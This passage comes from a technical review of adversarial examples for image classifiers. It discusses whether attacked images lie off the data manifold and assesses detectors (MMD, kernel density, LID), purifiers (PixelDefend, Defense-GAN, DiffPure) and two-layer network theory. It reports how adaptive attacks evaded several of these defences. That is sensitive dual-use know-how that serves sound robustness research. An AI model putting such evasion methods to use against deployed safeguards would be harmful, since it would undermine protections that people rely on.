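The kernel k(a, b) is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for dissimilar ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the statistic is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be chance, the test repeatedly reshuffles the images into two new sets and recomputes the statistic. The two original sets are judged different if their value is higher than about 95% of the reshuffled ones.

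On MNIST, the test needed 50 FGSM digits to report a difference in all 200 trials. It needed 100 for an attack that alters about 20 pixels per image, and it failed even with 500 for an attack on decision trees that alters about one pixel. The test detects altered images in general, including those with harmless changes. The MMD was 0.11 for untouched test digits, 0.60 for strong FGSM and 1.02 for ordinary blurring.

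A difference in distribution is also not enough to show that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions. A set of only cat images differs in distribution from CIFAR-10, even if every image in it is ordinary. The test also cannot identify which images in a set are adversarial, so Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. The retrained classifier caught over 80% of them on two of three datasets.

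### What Carlini and Wagner measured

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with pixel values scaled to a range of width 1, the CW attack needed an average change of only about 0.17 in Euclidean length. Hendrycks and Gimpel used an FGSM step that changes every pixel by 10/255, which gives a length of about 2.2, 13 times as large.

Carlini and Wagner first ran this attack without trying to evade any detector. The kernel density detector caught the attacked digits on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher estimated density than its original 80% of the time, so a detector that flags low density would usually rate the adversarial image as more normal than the original.

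The set-level test did no better. It found no difference between clean and attacked MNIST digits in sets of 100. On CIFAR-10, it found none even with the entire test set of 10,000 images.

The principal-component signal did appear on MNIST, but it came from the edges of the pictures. The digits are centred, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and hold less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. A typical attack makes the border slightly grey, and dividing that small change by such a tiny standard deviation gives an enormous score, which probably explains the 10 billion standard deviations. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

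The ten detectors tested included several neural networks trained to recognise attacks. One of these, which took its input from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. On CW images it caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28%. Attackers who knew the detector evaded all ten, but on CIFAR-10 they had to make changes about five times as large to evade the dropout measure.

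The 80% figure seems to contradict Feinman and colleagues, who found that density usually fell on CIFAR-10. Their attacks made larger changes, with average lengths between 0.48 and 3.45, but this may not fully explain the difference, because density still fell in 76% of cases for the attack with the smallest changes, a version of BIM that stops as soon as the prediction changes. The networks also differed (82.6% accurate in one study and 91.5% in the other), and Carlini and Wagner aimed for particular wrong classes. Neither paper separates these factors. Low density in feature space therefore depends on the attack and the network and is not a general property of adversarial images.

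### Why an attack can raise the density

The output layer's only input is the features, so an attack has to change the features until the output layer scores the wrong class highest. This moves them roughly towards the features of that class's training images. The density estimate also counts only neighbours from the predicted class, so once the prediction changes, being near training images of the wrong class raises the image's estimated density.

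Feinman and colleagues observed this movement on a few MNIST digits. With each step of BIM, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the time the prediction changed. They expected an attacked image to approach the wrong class's manifold without reaching it. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the attacked image often ends up closer to the wrong class's training images than the original was to its own class's. For example, with σ = 1, a training image at distance 2 from the original adds 0.018 to its density, while one at distance 1.5 from the attacked image adds 0.105, almost six times as much.

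Feinman and colleagues also ran a version of BIM that continues well past the point of misclassification. On CIFAR-10, 98.8% of the resulting images had a lower density than their originals, but only 4% had a higher dropout uncertainty. The network's predictions were therefore very confident even though the features had few neighbours in the predicted class. The attack probably kept raising the wrong class's logit after the features had passed the region where that class's training images lie. Such an image would have a low estimated density but an energy score typical of in-distribution images.

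The 80% result refutes the assumption that adversarial images always have low density under this estimator in this feature space. It does not show whether they have low density in pixel space. An attack works by changing an image's features, so the attacked image is most likely to look ordinary in feature space. Its pixels could still form a pattern that almost never occurs in natural photographs.

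The set-level test did compare pixels, but its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and attributed it to the test. The Gaussian kernel compares images by their overall pixel distance, which a small adversarial change barely affects, and earlier users had not tuned its bandwidth. The reshuffling step also gives misleading results when adversarial images depend on one another, as when an attacker makes several from one photograph.

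Gao and colleagues replaced the pixel kernel with one that compares a classifier's features, tuned it to detect differences, and used a resampling method that allows for dependence. The test then distinguished attacked sets from clean ones. This result is compatible with the higher densities that Carlini and Wagner measured, because a set with unusually high densities also differs from a clean set.

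### Measuring dimension instead of density

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, kept the assumption that adversarial images lie off the data manifold but argued that density was the wrong way to detect them. Their example has two points with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density. One point lies among data that extend mostly along a line, while the other has neighbours in many directions. These density measures do not distinguish the two points, but their estimated dimensions are 1.53 and 4.36 respectively.

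Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, and in a solid block it multiplies the number by eight. In general, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 2^m, where m is the dimension. Ma and colleagues estimated m from the distances r_1 to r_k between an input and its k nearest neighbours:

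LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k)]

The estimated dimension is 1.4 for neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 for neighbours at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension.

An attack can change every pixel, so Ma and colleagues expected it to move an image off its low-dimensional surface to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces. This would raise the estimate. (Kamkari and colleagues, in contrast, used low dimension to flag house numbers, but they measured the dimension of the data that a generative model had learned.)

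The detector computes the LID at every layer of the classifier, using the 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 clean images. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and attacked images then combines the values. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10. The two BIM columns are for the version of the attack that stops at misclassification and the version that continues past it.

| AUROC (%) | FGSM | BIM, stopping | BIM, continuing | CW |
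|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 64.9 | 68.4 | 98.7 | 91.4 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 70.5 | 81.6 | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| LID | 82.4 | 82.5 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| LID, trained on FGSM only | 82.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 | 93.3 |

The logistic regression learns from examples whether high or low values indicate an attack, so kernel density could have reached its 91.4% on CW images whether their density was low or high. The direction can differ between attacks. When Ma and colleagues trained the dropout measure only on FGSM, whose images tend to have high uncertainty, its AUROC on the continuing version of BIM was 2.7%, because those images have unusually low uncertainty. The best bandwidth for kernel density varied from 0.26 on CIFAR-10 to 3.79 on MNIST.

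The results for LID depended heavily on the attack's settings. The CW attack has a confidence parameter, which sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others. Ma and colleagues left it at 0, so their attacked images barely crossed the decision boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised it and retrained the detector for each setting on attacks made with that setting. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 99.1% at confidence 0 to 83.2% at confidence 20, and the share of attacks caught fell from 89% to 43%.

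Lu and colleagues also tried EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 43% of the images from one version of EAD, even at confidence 0. Training on five confidence levels together did not help, since the detector then caught less than 45% of the images from every attack. They also tested images made to fool a different network. On MNIST, at the highest confidence, the detector caught 31% of these EAD images, and almost all the ones it missed fooled the classifier.

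High LID might therefore largely indicate that an image lies close to a boundary. An image that has only just crossed into the wrong class would have neighbours from more than one class, while one pushed further in would have neighbours mostly from the wrong class, much like a normal image of that class. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

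Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection and robust classification are equivalent, apart from computing time and a factor of 2 in the size of the attack. This holds even though a detector only has to flag an adversarial input and doesn't need to recover the correct label.

Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust around a clean image x up to distance ε. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every other point within ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

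1. Take an attacked image x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, use its label, which must be correct.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any point that it accepts. At least one exists, because x itself is in range.
3. Use the label of the point found. It lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must also be correct.

The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The argument also works in reverse. A classifier robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector robust up to ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently.

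Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims of 14 detectors. If a detector resisted all attacks of size ε as well as its reported results suggested, there would have to be a classifier with at least the accuracy in the fourth column below. The last column shows the accuracy of the best robust classifiers that Tramèr used for comparison in 2021. Attack sizes are either Euclidean lengths or maximum changes per pixel.

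| Detector | Dataset | Attack size ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (max) | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | 4.2 (Euclidean) | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (max) | 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (max) | 76% | 30% |

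The reported results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, but none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, so stronger attacks would probably defeat the detectors.

The main weakness of this argument is that step 2 requires a search that is impractically slow for a neural network. A robust classifier that needs enormous computing time might be easier to build than a practical one, in which case a good detector would be less surprising. Tramèr doubted this because the evidence suggested that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power does, and the construction needs no extra data. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the predicted factor of 2. One classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255, and a separately designed detector guaranteed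 37% against changes of up to 8/255.

The theorem makes the detection claim much more demanding, because a rarity score that reliably caught every attack within ε while passing normal images would also largely solve robust classification up to ε/2. It does not show where adversarial images lie. It also does not rule out a detector that catches many attacks in practice, and it does not cover attacks such as adversarial patches, whose size is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

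### Testing batches of queries

Tramèr's construction needs a decision about each image, so it does not apply to tests that classify only whole batches. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, developed a batch test that needs far fewer images than earlier ones. They argued that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average, whereas attacks often change the spread of the features.

USAD combines two statistics. The first compares the spread of the features in the batch with the spread in a clean reference set. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images. The second compares the batch and the reference set on how each image's features vary when USAD adds random noise to it several times. USAD sets the threshold by reshuffling the images, which keeps the false alarm rate on clean batches at or below 5%.

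Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 images that PGD had changed by at most 4/255 per pixel. USAD flagged every batch of ten attacked images, while the feature-based test by Gao and colleagues flagged 29%. Against an attack designed to evade it, USAD flagged 82% of batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20.

These results show that attacked images differ from clean ones as a group, at least in a classifier's features, but not that each attacked image is rare. A group can have an unusual spread while many of its members lie in dense regions. Zhou and colleagues also note that harmless shifts can trigger the test if they change the same properties.

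Detection gets harder when attacks are a small part of the traffic. USAD flagged 90% of 50-image batches when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. If 10 of 10,000 images are attacks, about 190 of the 200 batches contain none, and the rest usually contain just one, or 2% of the batch. At a 5% false alarm rate, the clean batches would still produce nine or ten alarms.

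## Purification: moving attacked images back towards the training data

A purifier repairs suspicious inputs instead of flagging them. The defender trains a generative model on clean images, uses it to replace each input with a similar but more typical image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Purification also tests the claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions. If an attack works by moving an image out of the training distribution, moving the image back should restore the correct answer.

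### How attacked images score under a pixel density model

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) claimed that adversarial images lie in regions the training data doesn't cover, and that this is why networks misclassify them. They thought this could also explain why one adversarial image often fools several networks, since networks trained on the same data share the same gaps.

To test the idea, they trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to score images attacked with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. They turned each likelihood into a p-value by ranking it among the likelihoods of the N training images:

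p = (number of training images no more likely than the input + 1) / (N + 1)

If 499 of 50,000 training images are no more likely than the input, its p-value is about 0.01. Unseen clean images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should, while attacked images tended to have lower ones. The difference was clearer for FGSM and BIM than for DeepFool and CW. So attacked images can look rare in pixel space even though, in Carlini and Wagner's tests, they often looked more ordinary than their originals in feature space.

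However, random noise lowers the likelihood too. Only 175 of 10,000 clean test images needed more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 after Song and colleagues added noise of up to 8/255 per pixel. The classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, down from 92.0% of the clean ones. Low density in pixel space alone therefore doesn't explain why attacked images fool the classifier.

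Song and colleagues replied that nothing in the training data guarantees this tolerance of noise, which probably comes from the design of neural networks. They described a classifier that guesses at random whenever an image needs 4.5 bits or more. It would be about 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. This example supports part of the cause claim, since a classifier's accuracy on clean data doesn't determine what it does in low-density regions. It doesn't explain why real networks fail in adversarial directions but not in random ones.

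### The cleaning step in PixelDefend

PixelDefend tries to find the most likely image X* within a fixed distance of the input X:

maximise p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

An exact search is infeasible, so the method goes through the image row by row and sets each colour value to the most likely one within the allowed range, given the values already chosen. On CIFAR-10 the range was 16/255 in either direction. After cleaning, DeepFool and CW images could barely be told apart from normal ones by their p-values. The table shows a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy when the noise and the attacks are both capped at 8/255.

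| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92 | 87 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | 85 | 83 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 |

Cleaning worked best against DeepFool and CW, whose images had looked the least unusual under the density model.

All these attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the cleaning step and the classifier together, but failed, and took this as evidence that such attacks are hard to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports a successful joint attack that reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had claimed at essentially the same cap. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

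### MagNet, Defense-GAN and errors on the model's own manifold

*MagNet* (2017) combines detectors, which reject inputs far from the manifold of normal images, with a "reformer" network that moves the remaining inputs towards it. The paper claims protection only against attackers without full knowledge of the defence. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) describes an attack on MagNet that needed no access to the defender's networks and still succeeded more than 99% of the time, with only slightly larger changes to the images.

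*Defense-GAN* (2018) uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a random code z into an image. The defence searches for a code whose image G(z) is close to the input, then classifies G(z) instead. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce. According to the paper, the defence depends on how well the generator is trained.

*Obfuscated Gradients* tested Defense-GAN on handwritten digits and found codes z for which G(z) was close to an ordinary digit but the classifier misread it. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, because they already lie on the generator's manifold. The real search is imperfect and moves even these images, which made the defence harder to fool than a perfect version would be. Fooling it required a different attack, which succeeded 45% of the time.

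These misread digits are evidence against the claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions only if the generator's manifold matches that of real digits. A generator can produce shapes that nobody would write, and some of the misread images may be such shapes.

Another weakness of these defences, which Li, Bradshaw and Sharma pointed out in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2019), is that a separately trained generative model may rely on different features from the classifier, so it can accept an image that the classifier misclassifies. They instead used a single generative model both to classify images and to detect attacks. It accepts an image labelled "dog" only if the image is likely under its model of dog pictures. This worked well on digits and on a two-class task with airplanes and frogs, mostly against attackers unaware of the detector. But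 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, their fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly.

### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model in three steps:

1. Scale the attacked image x_a down slightly and add Gaussian noise ε, which gives √α·x_a + √(1 − α)·ε.
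2. Run the model's denoising process from this noise level back to zero. The standard version adds a little fresh noise along the way.
3. Classify the result.

After 100 of the 1,000 steps in a common noise schedule, α is about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 for pixel values between −1 and 1. An adversarial change of 8/255 is 0.063 on this scale, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The noise is meant to hide the attacker's fine pattern but leave the larger shapes recognisable, so it must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without erasing the object.

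Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by KL divergence. But the same is true of any two distributions, including pictures of cats and of dogs, so the theorem doesn't show that noise removes the attack before it removes the object. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. This limit equals the size of the attack when no noise is added and grows with the noise, so it cannot guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the original.

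In its original evaluation, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best classifier of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, with changes of at most 4/255, it kept 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. DiffPure also needs no examples of attacks. Against three types of attack, it kept between 55% and 71% accuracy, whereas classifiers trained on one type sometimes fell below 5% on another.

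One of their own tests suggested that this success came partly from the fresh noise added during denoising, and not only from moving images back towards the training data. When they used a denoising process that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly.

### Lower figures from stronger evaluations

An attacker who targets the whole system needs gradients through many denoising steps, which take a lot of memory to compute. Nie and colleagues saved memory by approximating these gradients numerically. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that this made the attacks too weak. With better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8%, and the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% for DiffPure in a setting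 where the original paper reported 71.3%. These figures put DiffPure well below the adversarially trained classifier it had seemed to beat.

Attacks that look more like natural variation do even more damage. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy against an attack that makes smooth changes, which are statistically closer to natural images than fine pixel patterns are. Two newer purifiers had substantially higher accuracy. The attack doesn't obey the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so this result is not directly comparable with the others.

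### Where purified images end up

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured distances on CIFAR-10 and found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean ones, contrary to the usual explanation that it brings them closer.

| Compared with the clean image | Attacked | Purified |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 1.08 | 3.64 |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 0.031 | 0.316 |
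| Structural similarity (1 means identical) | 0.965 | 0.796 |

The purified image was more than three times as far from the original as the attacked image was. Purification also moved images farther from the originals with two other versions of the denoising process, on ImageNet, and for images altered only by random noise.

Liu and Wei found that purification did move attacked images closer to the clean data as a group. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their features in a pretrained network. This is compatible with the first result, because a purifier can turn an attacked image of a cat into an image of a slightly different but plausible cat. But across purifiers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robustness.

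### Randomness and compression

Liu and Wei traced DiffPure's robustness to two other sources, one of which is the purifier's randomness. To measure its effect, they fixed the random draws, so that the attacker optimised against exactly the purifier used in the test. Accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet, while clean accuracy barely changed. About two thirds of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore came from the attacker not knowing the draws.

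Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* by revealing the purifier's random draws to the attacker in stages. A purifier with random denoising kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the noise added in the first step, but lost most of it when the attacker also knew the draws used in denoising. A purifier with deterministic denoising lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, which suggests that this noise does not simply wash out the attack.

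Randomness helps because the best attack for one set of random draws works poorly on another. Liu and Wei found an average correlation of only 0.08 between attacks made for different draws. An attack averaged over many draws had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack for the draws used in the test.

This hinders an attacker with a single attempt, but *DiffBreak* (2025) objects that attackers can resubmit an image. If each purification independently leads to a wrong label 30% of the time, ten attempts produce at least one error 97% of the time.

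The robustness that remains with fixed draws comes from compression. Let f be the purifier with its draws fixed, x₀ the clean image and η a small change. Liu and Wei define the compression rate as

CR = ‖f(x₀ + η) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖η‖

The standard purifier shrank changes to about 0.23 of their original length on average, a compression rate of 0.23. The clean and attacked images both move a long way, but they end up close to each other. Accuracy under attack was higher when compression was stronger. As the number of noising steps rose from 10 to 150, the compression rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20 and accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.3%. Liu and Wei also predicted the accuracy from the compression rate and the size of changes the classifier tolerates. For the standard purifier they predicted 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%.

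Denoising compresses displacements off the manifold much more than displacements along it. In their simplified model with Gaussian data, each denoising step multiplies a displacement along a direction of variance σ² by 1 − h/σ², where h is the step size. If h is 0.005, one step leaves 99.5% of a displacement in a direction with variance 1 and 50% of one in a direction with variance 0.01. After five steps, about 98% of the first remains and about 3% of the second. Their measurements on real diffusion models fit the same pattern.

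### Implications for the location claim

Compression gives some support to the claim that adversarial inputs lie in unexplored regions. Since a purifier largely preserves on-manifold changes, the attacks it undoes when its random draws are fixed probably depend at least partly on off-manifold changes. But almost any small change to an image lies partly off the manifold. Liu and Wei cite an estimate that CIFAR-100 images, which have 3,072 pixel dimensions, vary in only about 30 independent directions. If so, about 99% of a random change's squared length would lie off the manifold. Lying off the manifold therefore doesn't distinguish an attack from harmless noise, as PixelDefend's density scores had already suggested.

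A defence can also weaken an attack without using a model of natural images. Song and colleagues compared PixelDefend with feature squeezing, which only reduces the number of colours in an image and then smooths it. On CIFAR-10, with attacks capped at 8/255, feature squeezing kept 75% accuracy against DeepFool and 78% against CW, close to PixelDefend's 80% and 78%, but 0% against BIM. Since feature squeezing doesn't model the training data, its successes are not evidence that the attacked images lay outside the training distribution.

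Purifiers with and without such a model can also fail on the same images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, altered images by at most 4/255 to attack one diffusion purifier. The same images fooled eight other purifiers, including blurring filters and JPEG compression, 80.4% of the time on average.

Such failures are as hard to interpret as the successes. A purifier can fail because the attack stays on the manifold, because the purifier's model of the manifold is inaccurate, or because it compresses too weakly. *DiffBreak* adds that attacks on the whole system effectively target the diffusion model, steering it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Purification could therefore fail even when the attacked input lies far from the training data, as the location claim predicts it does.

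## Networks trained on data confined to a subspace

The claim that models fail on adversarial inputs because training never constrained them there is hard to test on photographs, since the exact region of pixel space that photographs occupy is unknown. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) provides the strongest argument for the claim. It assumes that the data lie in a known linear subspace and proves a version of the claim for two-layer networks.

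### Weights that keep their random starting values

Their network has one layer of m hidden neurons and computes

N(x) = Σ_i u_i · max(0, w_i·x)

The input x has d numbers. Neuron i computes the weighted sum w_i·x and is active if the sum is positive, in which case it passes the sum on. The sign of the network's output N(x) is the predicted class. Before training, every number in w_i is random with variance 1/d, and each output weight u_i is 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent then trains the w_i, while the u_i stay fixed.

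All the training inputs lie in a linear subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions perpendicular to all the data. For a training input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to w_i is a multiple of x, so each training step changes w_i only by adding multiples of training inputs. These all lie in P, so the part of w_i perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

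Suppose inputs have two coordinates and every training input lies on the horizontal axis. Training might change a neuron's weights from (0.3, −0.8) to (1.7, −0.8). The second weight has no effect on the neuron's output for any training input, because it always multiplies zero. But if an attacker changes the second coordinate from 0 to 0.5, the neuron's weighted sum falls by 0.4.

### How steep the network is away from the data

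One leftover weight may not matter much, but a network has many. Melamed and colleagues proved that at any point x_0 in P, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to P has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md))

Here k is the number of neurons active at x_0, so k/m is the fraction of neurons that are active, and ℓ/d is the fraction of dimensions perpendicular to the data subspace. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the input moves. Its perpendicular part is the sum, over the active neurons, of u_i times the part of w_i perpendicular to the subspace. Each of the k neurons contributes ℓ random numbers with variance 1/(md), so the squared length of the sum is about kℓ/(md). The theorem guarantees at least half of that squared length with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

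For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072. If the data filled a subspace of 216 dimensions, ℓ would be 2,856. With half the neurons active, the bound is √(0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)), or about 0.48, and the chance that it fails is below 1 in 10^77. If the output at x_0 is 1 and the slope stays the same, a step of about 2 in the steepest perpendicular direction brings the output to zero. That step is small compared with the length of an input whose values are all around 1, which is about 55.

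A random step of the same length in the unused directions would move the input just as far from the subspace, but would typically change the output only about 1/53 as much, because it would hardly line up with the leftover weights. In this model, that difference in alignment explains why noise is mostly harmless and attacks are not. Density alone could not explain this in the PixelDefend experiments. Even in the model, an attacker who leaves the subspace must also move in the direction of the leftover weights to cause an error.

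### One direction for every input

A steep slope at x_0 doesn't prove that the label changes, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. A second theorem constructs a perturbation that does change the label. It adds up the leftover parts of the weights of all neurons that push the output toward the opposite class, subtracts those of the neurons that push it toward the current class, and scales the result. This perturbation raises the weighted sums of the first group and lowers those of the second. Its direction is the same for every input, except that the sign flips with the predicted class, so one pattern can change the label of any point in P.

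The proof relies on random vectors in many dimensions being nearly perpendicular to one another. The perturbation contains each neuron's own leftover weights, which shift its weighted sum by an amount proportional to about ℓ/d, or 0.93 in the example. The other neurons' weights interfere by about √(ℓm)/d. That is 0.05 with 8 neurons and 0.55 with 1,000. To make sure that every neuron moves the right way, the theorem requires

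ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d)

With ℓ = 2,856 and d = 3,072, this condition holds for 8 hidden neurons but not for 9, and practical networks have thousands. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and judging by the interference figures, the construction often seems to work in wider networks too. The bound on the slope does not require this condition.

At this scale the second theorem also gives only a loose bound on the length of the perturbation, 8√2 · N(x_0) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ is the number of active neurons that push the output toward the opposite class. If these are a quarter of all neurons and the output is 1, the bound is about 47, nearly the length of the input. The theorem becomes informative as d grows, because the length of the input grows with √d and the bound does not. For networks of realistic size, the slope is better evidence than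 this bound that small perturbations exist.

### Shrinking the leftover weights

If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, making them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that the perpendicular slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m), where β is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) keeps the slope below 1/√d, or 0.018 in the example. If the slope stayed the same along the step, reducing an output from 1 to zero would then take a step of at least about 55.

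L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. The penalty multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, and the data never increase them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, about 44,000 steps shrink them by a factor of 78, enough to meet the same limit of 0.018.

They tested the first remedy, smaller starting weights in the first layer, on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. They had projected the digits onto 32 principal components so that the data lay in a subspace. With smaller starting weights, both unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the subspace needed larger changes to the input. Attacks inside the subspace needed about the same changes, so the remedy works only on the part of the problem that the theorems describe.

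### Photographs that vary a little in every direction

Real photographs do not lie in a subspace, so the theorem about frozen weights does not apply to them. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%, and they took this as a sign that assuming the data lie in a subspace is realistic. But the remaining 5% is spread over the other 2,856 components, and training can change the weights in any direction in which the data vary at all.

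Training may still change those weights very slowly. The 216 leading components have, on average, about 250 times the variance of the others. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, analysed this case for linear models, treating high-variance directions as on-manifold and low-variance ones as off-manifold. They found that the number of training steps needed in the low-variance directions grows with the ratio of the variances, so a ratio of 250 means roughly 250 times as many steps.

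One example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes birds from these insects, though it varies much less. The classifier quickly learns to use wing length and reaches a low error, then takes far longer to give the beak enough weight. Until it does, its boundary passes too close to many examples.

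If this is right, much longer training should make networks more robust. Haldar and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 4,000 epochs without adversarial examples, and it kept about 60% accuracy under PGD attacks of size 8/255, where such networks usually score 0%. This result needs checking with other attacks, because after such long training the loss may be too flat for PGD to find adversarial examples that exist. Networks with batch normalisation did not improve with longer training.

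If unused dimensions made networks vulnerable, compressing the data to its principal components before training should make them robust. Earlier experiments found that it did not, which is a problem for the simplest version of the claim that unexplored regions cause adversarial vulnerability. Slow training could explain this result, because the remaining components still differ widely in variance. But the vulnerability would then come from directions in which the training data did vary, though too little for gradient descent to learn them quickly.

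### The gap between pixels and data

The idea that unused dimensions matter predates these theorems. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) modelled each class as a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space and based their argument on the number of directions that lead off the manifold. A curve drawn on paper has one such direction at each point, while a 30-dimensional surface among CIFAR-10 images has 3,042, and a classifier can go wrong along any of them.

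Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, worked out how the size of an attack depends on this number. They first objected to Melamed and colleagues that the leftover parts cannot be the lasting cause of adversarial examples. Once a network classifies every example correctly, further training keeps increasing its weights while the leftover parts stay fixed, so in the limit those parts become negligible. This limit may be irrelevant in practice, though, because Melamed and colleagues calculated that once the outputs are moderately large, the gradients are so small that training effectively stops. Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights matter when training is finite.

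In their own model, the data form clusters, each with a class label and r dimensions inside a space of D pixel values. The gap is g = D − r. Each cluster has a small random shift in all D directions, with standard deviation τ. They proved that for a fully trained two-layer network, successful attacks exist both along the manifold and perpendicular to it. The table gives upper limits on the size of these attacks, omitting constants and factors that depend on the number and balance of the clusters.

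| | Euclidean length | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | r / (τ√g) | r√(log 2g) / (τg) |
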